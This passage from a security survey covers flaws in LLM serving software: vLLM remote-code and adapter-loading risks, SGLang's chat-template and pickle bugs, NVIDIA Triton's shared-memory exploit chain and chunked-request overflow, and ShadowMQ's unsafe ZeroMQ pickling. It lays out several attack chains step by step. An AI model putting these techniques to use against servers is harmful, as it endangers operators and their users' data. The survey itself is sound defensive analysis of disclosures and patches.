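The three flaws share a cause. The function that fetches and runs the code belongs to Transformers, and vLLM calls it in many places. Every call has to apply the operator's choice, and each patch corrected only some of them. A new model with an unusual component can introduce the mistake again. According to OSV's version ranges, every release before 0.18.0 had at least one of the flaws. That probably overstates the problem for very old releases, because the entry for CVE-2025-66448 lists every earlier version back to 0.0.1, including some that may not have had the faulty class.

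The switch also has a weakness that no patch can remove, because some models don't work without their own code. An operator who wants one of them has to turn the setting on and trust everything in the repository. Sometimes the packager makes the choice instead. Intel's ready-made serving images can allow or block remote code automatically, and Intel describes forcing it off as the hardened setting.

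### Changing a running vLLM server

An operator can also change what vLLM serves without restarting it, most often to add a LoRA adapter, since one base model with twenty adapters is far cheaper to run than twenty separate models. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documents a call that loads an adapter from a given path under a given name. The operator has to enable the call with both a startup option and an environment variable. With a further option, the new adapter replaces an existing one of the same name. The developers provide this option for reinforcement learning, where a training program keeps producing better weights. An attacker with access to the call could replace an adapter that other customers are using, and their requests to that name would then go to the attacker's adapter.

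vLLM's API key does cover the adapter call, but the same key covers ordinary chat requests. If an operator gives customers that key and connects them directly to vLLM, any of them can load adapters once the feature is on.

With plugins called resolvers, a caller can load an adapter without using the loading call. When a request names a model that vLLM doesn't recognize, a resolver looks for an adapter of that name and loads it. One resolver searches a local folder, and another downloads from Hugging Face repositories that the operator has listed. An ordinary inference request can therefore make the server fetch new weights, which is a management task. The developers call remote downloads insecure and say they are not for production.

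vLLM's warnings have become stricter over time. In an earlier edition of its adapter documentation, vLLM called the feature "risky as users may participate in model adapter management". The newer text rules it out in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted, and the current security guide states that dynamic loading "is not a secure operation". An older edition of vLLM's guide had no section on adapters and no list of unprotected calls. It mainly told operators to isolate the network. An operator who set up a server from the old guide could have followed all of its advice and never learned about these calls.

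vLLM also has a development mode, which is off by default. It adds calls that put the engine to sleep, clear its caches and reveal its configuration. One of them, `/collective_rpc`, lets the caller invoke arbitrary methods on the engine, and vLLM's guide labels it "extremely dangerous". The API key protects none of these calls. The guide tells operators never to enable development mode in production.

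Some calls that change the model are available outside this mode. Servers that generate text expose `/update_weights` without requiring a development switch or checking for an API key. The call lets a training program send new weights to the server, and how much a stranger could do with it presumably depends on whether the operator has set up such a transfer. Calls that pause the server or cancel other users' requests also require neither the switch nor a key.

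Plugins can add endpoints, including some that reach the same engine methods as `/collective_rpc`. vLLM loads these endpoint plugins only if the operator names them. Once loaded, a plugin can silently replace an existing endpoint, such as the one for chat, by registering the same address, because vLLM doesn't yet check for conflicts. But vLLM loads all the plugins it finds that extend the engine itself, unless the operator narrows the list.

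### SGLang and the program in the chat template

The SGLang flaw CVE-2026-5760 involved the model's chat template, which few people think of as code. The GGUF format packs a model's weights, vocabulary and chat template into a single file. The template is written in Jinja2, a language that web developers use to fill in pages. Jinja2 has loops and conditions, and a template can look up the properties of the Python objects it receives. By following these properties from one object to the next, a template can reach Python functions that run operating-system commands.

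Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks this route for templates from untrusted sources. In the part of SGLang that handles reranking, which sorts documents by how well they match a query, the developers had used the ordinary mode. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes the attack that Stuart Beck reported:

1. The attacker creates a GGUF file whose chat template contains both a hidden command and a certain phrase. The phrase makes SGLang use the vulnerable reranking code.
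2. An operator downloads the file and loads it.
3. Someone sends a request to the reranking address, `/v1/rerank`.
4. SGLang fills in the template in order to lay out the request, and the command runs with the permissions of the server.

Any user who asks the server to rank documents can trigger the command, not just the attacker. An operator who loads the model and watches for suspicious activity only at startup will see none. The attacker needs access to the reranking endpoint only to choose when the command runs.

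Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives a score of 9.8 and states that the attack needs no authentication. The score seems too high, because the formula gives 9.8 when nobody has to cooperate with the attacker, and here an operator has to load the attacker's file. The same condition lowered the score of CVE-2026-22807 in vLLM to 8.8, with otherwise identical ratings. However, operators routinely download models from strangers, so the condition is not much of an obstacle.

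CERT/CC published its note on April 20, 2026, without a patch, because SGLang's maintainers had not replied. A working exploit was already public. On April 29, the maintainers merged a fix that switched the reranking code to the sandboxed mode, and they released it in version 0.5.11. CERT/CC had last updated its note two days before the merge, so the note still listed no patch. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) identified the affected software by a commit hash instead of a release number, so it was little help to an operator checking an installation.

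Wiz compares the flaw to one from 2024 in llama-cpp-python, which also runs GGUF models. The SGLang developers had both a known example of the mistake and a remedy already available in Jinja2.

Three months later, CERT/CC announced six more flaws in SGLang. Two of them allowed code execution through calls that change weights and adapters at run time. vLLM has similar calls, but their documented risk is a change in the model's behavior.

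One flaw was in SGLang's `/update_weights_from_disk` endpoint, which replaces the model's weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that SGLang could fall back to reading `.bin` files with PyTorch's loader in its unrestricted mode, which executes pickle instructions. A caller could point the server at a repository of pickled weights, even if the operator had started it with a safetensors model. The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.15.

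The other, CVE-2026-15969, was in a call that accepts an adapter inside the request, as pickled data. According to CERT/CC, an attacker did not have to log in to exploit it. SGLang's developers knew that pickle was dangerous and had written a safer reader with a list of forbidden functions. CERT/CC describes the list as incomplete. An attacker needs only one useful function that is missing from the list, and Python and its libraries contain a great many. A list of permitted functions would have been shorter and easier to get right, since an adapter consists of little more than arrays of numbers.

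### How far trust in the operator goes

The developers have a reasonable case for leaving these features in place. Loading a model resembles installing a program, and nobody considers an administrator's ability to install programs a flaw. NVIDIA states that whoever builds and deploys the system is ultimately responsible for its security. Removing the features would also disrupt legitimate uses, because researchers need custom model code and training programs need to update weights quickly.

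The argument holds when only the operator can reach the loading calls, the server is on an isolated network, and the models come from people the operator has reason to trust. A lab that trains its own models and serves them on a private cluster meets these conditions. Someone who already has full control of the machine gains nothing from a call that can run code on it.

Even then, anyone trusted to add models must also be trusted with other users' data. If several teams in a company share a Triton server without a sandbox and each can add its own models, each team's code can probably read the other teams' inputs. The company may have meant only to let them publish models.

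Defaults matter because many operators never change them. Triton's `none` mode and vLLM's disabled adapter loading support the developers' position, since an operator must deliberately change these defaults before a caller can load anything. TorchServe's management port, which was open by default, undermined that position. vLLM's unprotected `/update_weights` endpoint falls in between. The guide clearly discloses the lack of protection, but an operator who sets an API key could easily assume that the key covers every call that changes the model.

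The argument fails completely for the `trust_remote_code` flaws. The developers asked operators to decide whether to allow remote code, and vLLM ran it even though these operators had refused. vLLM's advisories treat the bypasses as vulnerabilities rather than intended behavior. Triton's logging flaw is similar, because an operator who lets a colleague change the log settings has no reason to expect that the colleague can then rewrite scripts elsewhere on the machine.

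Models from public hubs are the hardest case because the developers' advice covers only who may send a loading request. Here a legitimate operator sends the request, and the hostile code comes from the model's author. Even if the operator had closed every port, required a password for every call and given no one else permission to load models, vLLM before 0.14.0 would still have run the author's Python at startup.

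## The 2025 NVIDIA Triton flaws: from an error message to control of the server

In 2025 Wiz found a way to attack Triton using calls the server offers to ordinary clients. The attacker doesn't need a login, a malicious model or permission to load one. NVIDIA fixed the flaws on August 4, 2025, and its bulletin also covered memory corruption in the code that reads HTTP requests.

### How the Python backend uses shared memory

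Triton's Python backend has a C++ component and a separate process, called the stub, that runs the model's code. The two pass every input and output, which can be large, through shared memory, a block of memory that several processes can open at once. One process writes data there, and the other reads it.

On Linux, a program creates such a block under a name, and the block appears as a file in `/dev/shm`. Another program can open it by the same name. The backend's name for its own region ends in 32 random hexadecimal digits, far too many to guess. Besides model data, the region holds the messages that the C++ component and the stub exchange, and the structures that keep those messages in order. Wiz points out that this design is safe only while the name stays private.

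Triton also lets clients on the same machine pass data through shared memory. A client can put a large input, such as a batch of images, into a shared region and then send Triton a short request that refers to it. Triton can put its answer into shared memory too. According to NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension*, the client must create the region and then register it with Triton. Only a program on the machine can create a region, but the registration call comes in over the network like any other. A remote caller who knows the name of an existing region can therefore register it.

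Several backends depend on the Python backend, which is partly why Wiz chose to study it. A model configured for one of these backends may still use the Python backend for part of the work, so operators can't rule out the problem by checking that their models use a different backend.

### The chain step by step

1. The attacker sends a request too large for the backend's shared region. The backend tries to enlarge the region, fails and raises an error. Triton returns the text of the error to the caller, with the full name of the private region in it. This leak is CVE-2025-23320.
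2. The attacker calls the public registration API and gives it the leaked name. Triton accepts the name without checking whether the region belongs to a client or to its own backend.
3. The attacker sends inference requests that use the registered region for their input or output. If it is the input, Triton reads the backend's private data and feeds it to the model. If it is the output, Triton writes the model's results over that data.
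4. The attacker uses this access to change what the backend finds in its own memory, with the aim of making it run the attacker's code.

Apart from the size of the first request, these calls look like normal use of documented features. How much an attacker can read in step 3 presumably depends on the model. A model that returns its input almost unchanged would reveal the region's contents, while a classifier would return only a label.

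Wiz outlined two ways to carry out the last step. One is to corrupt structures in the region that contain pointers, the memory addresses a program follows to find other data. If the attacker changes a pointer, the backend may read or write outside the region. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes two flaws of this general kind in the Python backend, an out-of-bounds write (CVE-2025-23319) and an out-of-bounds read (CVE-2025-23334).

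The other way is to forge messages and put them in the queue. The backend's message code was written for traffic between its own two processes, so an outsider who can insert messages can exploit any mistake in that code.

### What Wiz showed and what a rival team proved

Wiz published the leaked error message and explained how the registration API accepts the name. For the last step, it named the two approaches and some of the structures involved but withheld the rest. Its account contains no exploit code and no example of a command running on a server. Wiz says the chain can "potentially" give an attacker complete control.

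Better evidence that attackers could take control of the server comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on current software. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a vulnerability program of the security company Trend, runs it. The Berlin contest in May 2025 was the first with an AI category, and Triton was one of the targets. Childs (2025) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* that Wiz could not get its Triton exploit working in the time allowed. The attempt took place on May 15, the day Wiz reported its chain to NVIDIA, so the exploit was probably a version of the same chain.

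The next day, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Qrious Secure used four bugs to take over Triton, in what Childs called the first full win against it. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, 2025) lists all seven attempts. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz run FuzzingLabs, a security company that also competed.

| Day | Team | Result against Triton | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Summoning Team | Worked, with a bug NVIDIA already knew | $15,000 |
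| May 15 | Viettel Cyber Security | Worked, with a bug NVIDIA already knew | $15,000 |
| May 15 | Wiz | Not working in time | None |
| May 16 | FuzzingLabs | Worked, with a bug NVIDIA already knew | $15,000 |
| May 16 | Qrious Secure | Worked, with four bugs | $30,000 |
| May 17 | FPT NightWolf | Counted as a bug NVIDIA already knew | $15,000 |
| May 17 | STAR Labs | Failed | None |

NVIDIA knew about so many of the bugs because, according to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, it had assigned four engineers to audit Triton and another NVIDIA target before the contest, and they had found more than 20 bugs. NVIDIA had not yet released fixes for the ones the contestants used, so operators running the latest version were still exposed.

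ZDI's later advisories, on flaws that Ninh and Dang had reported, supply some of the details Wiz left out. Zero Day Initiative's *SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes an error message that contains sensitive information. Vulners (2025), a vulnerability database, links this advisory to CVE-2025-23320, so two teams had found the same leak. *LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes a read past the end of a data structure, which Vulners identifies as CVE-2025-23333.

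The most serious of the three is *IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025). IPC (inter-process communication) is the traffic between the backend's own processes. A crafted message could make Triton write past the end of a buffer, and an attacker who combined this with other flaws could run code as root. This attack is very close to Wiz's idea of forging messages. The three advisories don't mention the missing check on registration, but it may well have been the fourth bug in the winning chain, because the attacker needs some way to connect a leaked name to the memory behind it.

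### Why the scores understate the chain

The three flaws in Wiz's chain all have severity scores below the maximum of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) gives the leaked name 7.5. Hungary's national cybersecurity institute (NKI) lists the write at 8.1 in *CVE-2025-23319* and the read at 5.9 in *CVE-2025-23334*.

CVSS normally rates each flaw by itself. All three ratings list the scope as unchanged, so each score is the sum of the values for ease of attack and damage, rounded up.

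| Flaw | Attack complexity | Ease | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked name (CVE-2025-23320) | Low | 3.9 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CVE-2025-23334) | High | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CVE-2025-23319) | High | 2.2 | 5.9 | 8.1 |

The leak is easy to exploit but can't change anything on the server. The write can do full damage, but its "high" complexity rating lowers its score. That rating means the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Needing to know a random 32-digit name would be such a condition, but the leak supplies the name. An attack as easy as the leak and as damaging as the write would score 9.8, the sum of 3.9 for ease of exploitation and 5.9 for damage.

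OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) rates the write as low in complexity, which gives a score of 9.8 with the other ratings unchanged. Both scores are defensible, since 8.1 fits a server where the attacker has no way to learn the name and 9.8 fits any server that also had the leak.

Operators who patch in order of severity and postponed everything scored below 9 would have left the whole chain in place. Fixing only the flaw scored 8.1 would still have left a leak that could help an attacker exploit the next memory flaw. vLLM had a similar problem with an error message that revealed a memory address.

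### Half a million chunks in one request

The highest-scoring flaws in the August bulletin, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, are unrelated to the Python backend. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits found them in the first month of the job, while practicing with tools that search source code for dangerous patterns. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) explains both flaws.

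The tool flagged the use of `alloca` in the code that handles HTTP requests. This function reserves space on the stack, the memory where a thread keeps short-lived data for the functions it is running. The stack has a fixed size, and `alloca` does not check whether the requested space will fit. Programmers can use it safely for small amounts known in advance, but in Triton the amount depended on the sender of the request.

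Triton uses a library that stores an incoming request in segments. Before reading the request, Triton counted the segments and reserved 16 bytes on the stack for each. An ordinary request usually arrives as a single segment, so the engineer at first thought the problem was theoretical.

Chunked transfer encoding, a standard feature of HTTP, made the attack practical. It lets a client send a message in pieces, each preceded by its length, without stating the total length in advance. The HTTP standard sets no limit on the number of pieces. A piece with one byte of content takes six bytes on the network, and if the library stores each piece as its own segment, Triton reserves 16 bytes for it.

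The published test used 523,800 such chunks, which take up about 3.1 megabytes on the network and 8,380,800 bytes on the stack. Linux commonly gives a thread a stack of 8,388,608 bytes, so fewer than 8,000 bytes would remain for everything else. Triton ran past the end of the stack and crashed. A debugger showed that the segment count matched the number of chunks.

The same pattern appeared in the calls that run inference, list, load and unload models, change logging and tracing settings, and register shared memory. Most of these calls require no authentication by default. An attacker could crash the server through the inference call alone, so blocking the management calls would not have solved the problem. A gateway that collects the whole request before forwarding it in one piece would probably have prevented the crash, but Triton itself offered no such protection.

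It is less certain whether an attacker could do more than crash the server. The engineer wrote a program that tried many arrangements of chunks, recorded the state of the server after each crash and restarted it. Some arrangements gave partial control over memory, but none led to code execution. Trail of Bits still calls remote code execution "a realistic outcome" and cites Wiz's work, but this is weak support because Wiz's chain uses different flaws in a different part of Triton.

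Both flaws are scored 9.8, which reflects full damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The published test shows only a loss of availability, which would score 7.5 with the same ease of attack. The lower score better matches what has been shown publicly, but NVIDIA lists code execution in its bulletin as something that "might" happen, and a cautious vendor has reason to assume the worst about a stack overflow.

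### Other flaws from the same summer

Ventuzelo and Benazzouz count 17 CVEs in the August disclosure. NVIDIA had fixed some of them before announcing them. According to *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, a notice from the South Korean security company AhnLab, version 25.05 fixed CVE-2025-23323 to CVE-2025-23327 and one other flaw, and version 25.06 fixed two more. The remaining nine, including Wiz's three and Trail of Bits' two, required version 25.07.

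One of those nine was CVE-2025-23317, another flaw in the HTTP server. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists its severity as 9.1 and describes its effect as a reverse shell, a command session that the victim's machine opens back to the attacker. GCVE (2025) classifies the cause as an overflow on the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs. If the Council's description is accurate, this flaw alone could give an attacker control of the server, without a leaked name. Researchers have written far less about it than about Wiz's chain, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

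Most of the other entries in NVIDIA's bulletin concern crashes. In some, an invalid request made Triton calculate a number too large for the space reserved for it, so the result wrapped around to a wrong value. In another, an invalid request made Triton try to allocate too much memory.

FuzzingLabs' winning entry used command injection rather than memory corruption. Triton included the model's name in the shell command that started the Python backend's stub, and it did not check the name for special shell characters. Someone who sent a request to load a model could put a command in the name, and Triton would run it. FuzzingLabs got root access this way. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23316, in September 2025.

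The attack used a model-load request, which a server in Triton's default `none` mode should have refused. The flaw's score of 9.8 doesn't reflect this limit. Wiz's chain and the chunked request didn't require the server to accept model-load requests, so they are the greater danger to a server that follows NVIDIA's advice on loading models.

FuzzingLabs also found that a malicious PyTorch model could make Triton reveal addresses from a standard system library, which would help an attacker get around ASLR. Overlong or deeply nested JSON, the text format of many requests, could crash the server through several of its calls.

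### What NVIDIA changed

Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day and published patches on August 4, the same day Wiz released its account. Wiz advised operators to update both the server and the Python backend to 25.07, since people who build their own version of Triton may install the two separately.

Trail of Bits published the code changes that fixed the chunked-request flaws. Triton now allocates its list of segments on the heap. If there isn't enough memory, it returns an error to the caller and keeps running. NVIDIA also added tests intended to catch the same mistake in future versions. At least one of the two flaws had been in the code for more than five years.

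It is harder to tell how 25.07 broke Wiz's chain, because neither NVIDIA nor Wiz describes the patch. In its bulletin, NVIDIA only tells operators to install the new release and read the deployment guide. The patch could have stopped step 1 by removing the region's name from the error message, or step 2 by refusing to register the backend's own regions.

A second disclosure suggests that 25.07 did not fully separate clients from the private region. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced CVE-2025-23329, a flaw that let an attacker corrupt memory by "identifying and accessing the shared memory region used by the Python backend". That closely matches the first three steps of Wiz's chain. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23329*, the flaw affected every version before 25.08, so operators who had installed 25.07 a few weeks earlier had to update again. NVIDIA warned only of denial of service this time.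 The attacker may also have had to find the region without the old error message.

NVIDIA made a more thorough change in April 2026 by turning off shared memory for clients by default, starting with version 26.04. Operators can enable it with an option when they start the server. Triton Inference Server's *Release 2.68.0 corresponding to NGC container 26.04* lists this as a breaking change because applications that depend on the feature stop working until the operator adds the option. With the feature off, an attacker who learns the region's name cannot register it.

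Before that change, an operator who didn't use client shared memory could have got much the same protection by blocking the registration call. NVIDIA's deployment guide says that the ready-made server includes the shared-memory API and advises operators to expose only what they need. A gateway that forwarded only inference requests would have stopped Wiz's chain at step 2. An operator could also have required a shared secret for the shared-memory calls, with separate settings for HTTP and gRPC. Both measures depended on the operator knowing that remote users could also reach a feature meant to speed up local programs.

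### Evidence of attacks

Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the August 2025 flaws. On August 6, CISA's analysts recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23317, according to GCVE (2025), which lists the same assessment for CVE-2025-23311. Particle.news' *NVIDIA Releases Triton Server Version 25.07 to Patch Critical Python-Backend Flaws*, a short news digest, also reported no evidence of attacks when NVIDIA announced the patches.

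These assessments date from the first days after the disclosure, when few attackers would have had time to build an exploit. In the same entries, CISA rates the technical impact of both flaws as "partial", meaning an attacker would not gain total control. This rating agrees with Trail of Bits' results for the chunked requests but is hard to reconcile with the reverse shell in the description of CVE-2025-23317.

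An attack could also go unnoticed. When NVIDIA patched more Triton flaws in spring 2026, heise online's *AI Tools* reported no signs of attacks, but added that it was unclear how administrators could tell whether a machine had already been attacked.

### Triton's bulletins in 2026

Researchers kept finding ways to crash Triton through its HTTP interface. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that converts a request's buffer to JSON. An attacker could trigger an unhandled error without logging in. NVIDIA's release notes for 26.01 mention a malicious request that could use up all the system's memory, and the notes for 26.02 mention a malformed header that could stop the server.

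The spring group that heise covered contained five Triton flaws. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, one of them, CVE-2026-24146, let an attacker crash the server by exploiting poor input checks and a large number of outputs. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026) described another flaw, which allowed a denial of service through highly compressed data. Such data presumably takes up far more memory once the server unpacks it.

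A more serious flaw, CVE-2026-24207, was in the access restrictions themselves and let an attacker bypass authentication by an alternate path. NVIDIA disclosed it on May 19, 2026, as one of eight flaws, by the count in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051916* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* lists code execution among the possible results, and *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) from CERT.hr, Croatia's national response team, gives the flaw a score of 9.8. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) names 26.03 as the version to install.

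NVIDIA's release notes suggest that the alternate path ran through the endpoints that let Triton answer requests in the formats of Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services for running models. In release 26.03, the developers began applying the operator's HTTP restrictions to these endpoints. Before that, an operator could require a secret for the standard version of a call while the cloud version remained open. If this was the flaw, it affected only servers with one of the cloud formats turned on. SageMaker support is off by default, and Vertex AI support turns on only in a particular environment.

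The developers needed several attempts to close such gaps. The release notes for 26.04 again mention restrictions on the SageMaker endpoint. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) described another bypass by an alternative path and gave it a score of 6.5. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07* then extended the restriction on inference to one more SageMaker call. According to NVIDIA's deployment guide, the Vertex AI endpoint still runs with no restrictions if someone builds Triton without its ordinary HTTP server.

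Versions 26.04 and 26.07 also each fixed a use-after-free bug in the Python backend, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. NVIDIA tightened the rules for model names in 26.03 and 26.04, several months after fixing the flaw that had let FuzzingLabs hide a command in one.

Two notices from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security show how quickly a Triton version goes out of date. In August 2026, *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed versions before 26.05 as vulnerable. Three weeks later, *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) extended the range to 26.06, which NVIDIA had released only that summer.

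## ShadowMQ: unsafe pickle messages copied between LLM engines

Wiz's attack on Triton used shared memory that NVIDIA had meant only for the server's own processes. Language-model engines also have internal channels, often built with the messaging library ZeroMQ, and several engines used pickle to read incoming messages. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described this flaw in six projects and argued that it had spread because developers copied one another's code.

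The ShadowMQ flaws differ a lot in how dangerous they are. Some sockets accepted connections on every network interface. In other cases, an attacker first needed an account on the machine or control of another server in the cluster.

### Why engines send so many messages

The largest models don't fit in the memory of one GPU, or even of one machine, so engines divide them. The usual method is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer. AMD's *ATOM Distributed Inference Guide* explains this method for AMD's engine, ATOM. No GPU can finish a layer alone, so all of them have to work on the same requests at the same time, and a coordinating process has to send them instructions for what to compute next. When there is more traffic than one copy of a model can handle, operators run several copies, which is called data parallelism. ATOM starts a separate process for each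 copy, and a manager distributes the requests among them.

### Who listens and who connects

ZeroMQ delivers bytes, and the programs at either end interpret them. According to the documentation for PyZMQ, the library's Python version, one socket in each connection binds to an address and listens there, and the other connects to it. Either socket can send the data. An attacker with network access can connect to a listening socket, but not to one that only connects outward.

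ZeroMQ has several types of socket, which determine how messages flow:

- A ROUTER socket keeps track of many partners and can address a message to one of them. In one of NVIDIA's inference libraries, a coordinator binds a ROUTER socket and waits for all its workers to connect. ATOM hands out requests through ROUTER sockets and their usual partners, DEALER sockets.
- PUSH and PULL sockets carry messages in one direction. ATOM uses them to collect outputs.
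- A PUB socket broadcasts to every SUB socket that has subscribed. vLLM uses a variant called XPUB, which also receives the subscription notices, so the sender can count its receivers before it starts.

### From the network to pickle in two lines

PyZMQ includes two convenience functions, `send_pyobj()` and `recv_pyobj()`, for sending and receiving Python objects. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* shows the two-line receiving function, which takes a message from the socket and passes the bytes to `pickle.loads`. A pickle can make Python call any function it names, so anyone who can deliver a message to `recv_pyobj()` can run code on the receiving machine, even though ZeroMQ and pickle are both working as designed.

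An older edition of PyZMQ's guide described the functions as convenient rather than fast, did not mention security, and showed how to compress a pickle before sending it. The current edition states that calling `recv_pyobj()` means "explicitly trusting incoming messages with full arbitrary code execution". The maintainers improved the guide after Oligo raised the problem with them in 2024. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the issue had "been addressed" in PyZMQ, but only the documentation changed, and `recv_pyobj()` still unpickles whatever arrives.

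The new guide also includes an example of signing pickles so that the receiver can reject forged ones. As printed, the example fails with an error instead of leaving a socket unprotected. It misspells the name of a Python library and uses a variable it never defines.

### Llama Stack, where Oligo started

Oligo first noticed the pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. It reported the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, on September 29, 2024, and Meta released a fixed version, 0.0.41, on October 10. The flaw was in the default inference code, Meta Reference, so operators who had connected Llama Stack to a different engine or a cloud service were not affected.

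Oligo attributed the flaw to `recv_pyobj()`. Meta's patch to Llama Stack, *JSON serialization for parallel processing queue*, shows that the code also unpickled messages without that function. The code that picked up waiting requests took raw bytes from the socket and called `pickle.loads` on them directly. A developer who searched only for `recv_pyobj()` would have missed this call.

It is less clear how many attackers could have reached the socket. Oligo Security wrote that an attack was possible "in scenarios where the ZeroMQ socket is exposed over the network", and its demonstration looked for open ports on the same machine. This uncertainty may explain why the flaw's severity scores differ so much. Meta gave it 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on October 24, according to GCVE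 (2024).

### Copied code or the same mistake

Oligo then looked for the pattern in other engines and reported that five more unpickled messages from an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket. The five included Max Serve, an inference server from Modular, and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft.

The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo published weaker evidence for the other projects.

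| Project | Published evidence about the code's origin | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang | A comment in the vulnerable file credits vLLM | Copying |
| Modular Max Serve | Oligo states that it borrowed logic from vLLM and SGLang, but quotes no comment or matching lines | Probable copying |
| TensorRT-LLM | None beyond the similar pattern | Resemblance |
| Sarathi-Serve | None beyond the similar pattern | Resemblance |
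| Llama Stack | Oligo found the flaw here first | Resemblance |

Oligo's account doesn't support The Hacker News's description of the Llama Stack flaw as the "root cause" of the others, which suggests that the code began at Meta. Oligo found the flaw first in Llama Stack, but it may have existed elsewhere earlier. The code also differs. In Llama Stack, one process sent tasks to another and got results back, whereas the vLLM flaw that Oligo links to SGLang was in a one-way broadcast to many machines. Both teams could easily have made the mistake independently, since PyZMQ offered pickle as a convenience and its guide gave no warning.

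A code review on GitHub (2025) shows how ordinary the practice seemed. In April 2025, SGLang's developers were discussing images that used too much GPU memory, and a reviewer remarked that "ZMQ uses pickle to serialize data". The reviewer was concerned about the overhead of copying data between the GPU and the CPU. The remark is also inaccurate, because ZeroMQ itself doesn't use pickle. Programmers choose pickle or accept it as a default.

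Miggo's *CVE-2025-60455*, a security company's reading of the patches, found that Modular's class for receiving ZeroMQ messages used `pickle.loads` by default. Any developer who reused the class without knowing this would have added another unsafe socket. The flaw could therefore spread within one project through a shared class, as well as between projects through copied code.

### Three vLLM flaws with different reach

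vLLM's maintainers disclosed three flaws of this kind in the spring of 2025. In all three, vLLM unpickled a message from another machine, but an attacker needed very different access in each case.

CVE-2025-32444 was in vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), the ZeroMQ sockets listened on all network interfaces, so anyone who could reach the port could send a pickle. Corgea, a security company that reproduces vLLM's advisory, traces the flaw to a call to `recv_pyobj()` and notes that it resembled one in an earlier vLLM advisory. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18216* (2025) credits a researcher called Kexinoh, so Oligo apparently didn't discover it.

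INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives it 9.8. The scorers disagree only about whether the damage can spread beyond vLLM itself. Both rate the attack as easy and the damage as total, which is accurate for a server with the Mooncake integration and an open port.

CVE-2025-47277 affected PyNcclPipe, another way for vLLM to transfer KV caches, and did not involve ZeroMQ. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) explains that the cache data travelled between GPUs, while control messages went over ordinary network connections and vLLM passed them to `pickle.loads`. vLLM set up these connections with TCPStore, a PyTorch component that processes use to find one another and exchange small pieces of data.

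The operator was supposed to give vLLM a private network address with the `--kv-ip` option. vLLM passed that address to PyTorch's TCPStore, which used it only to tell clients where to connect and listened on every interface. An operator who had read vLLM's security guide and chosen a private address would still have been exposed unless a firewall blocked the port. PyTorch's behavior was intentional, so vLLM had to work around it.

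Three parties reported the flaw independently, including a researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. The advisory's demonstration sets the address to 0.0.0.0, so it proves that a message can run code but doesn't test a private address. Readers have to rely on the maintainers' explanation for that case.

Of the three flaws, CVE-2025-30165 is the one Oligo includes in ShadowMQ and the hardest to reach. It affected deployments that used tensor parallelism across several machines. The primary machine listened on an XPUB socket, and the secondary machines connected to it with SUB sockets. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) explains that the secondary machines unpickled whatever they received. Because these machines did not listen for connections on that channel, an outsider could not simply connect to one and send it a message.

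An attacker had two main ways around this. One was to take over the primary machine and broadcast malicious pickles to the others. The other was to get between the machines on their local network, for example by ARP cache poisoning, which vLLM's advisory mentions. Computers on a local network use ARP to find which device has a given address. An attacker on that network can send false replies so that a secondary machine connects to the attacker's computer instead of the primary.

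| | CVE-2025-32444 | CVE-2025-47277 | CVE-2025-30165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in use | Mooncake integration | PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine | Tensor parallelism across machines with the V0 engine |
| What the attacker needs | Access to the port | Access to the port | The primary machine or the network path |
| Affected versions | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 |
| Score | 9.8 or 10 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
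| Maintainers' response | Patch in 0.8.5 | Private address enforced from 0.8.5 | No patch; advice to secure the network |

The scoring formula gives CVE-2025-47277 and CVE-2025-30165 the same value for damage, about 5.9. The value for ease of attack is about 3.9 for the first but only 2.1 for the second, because an attacker exploiting the second needs access to the adjacent network and some existing privileges.

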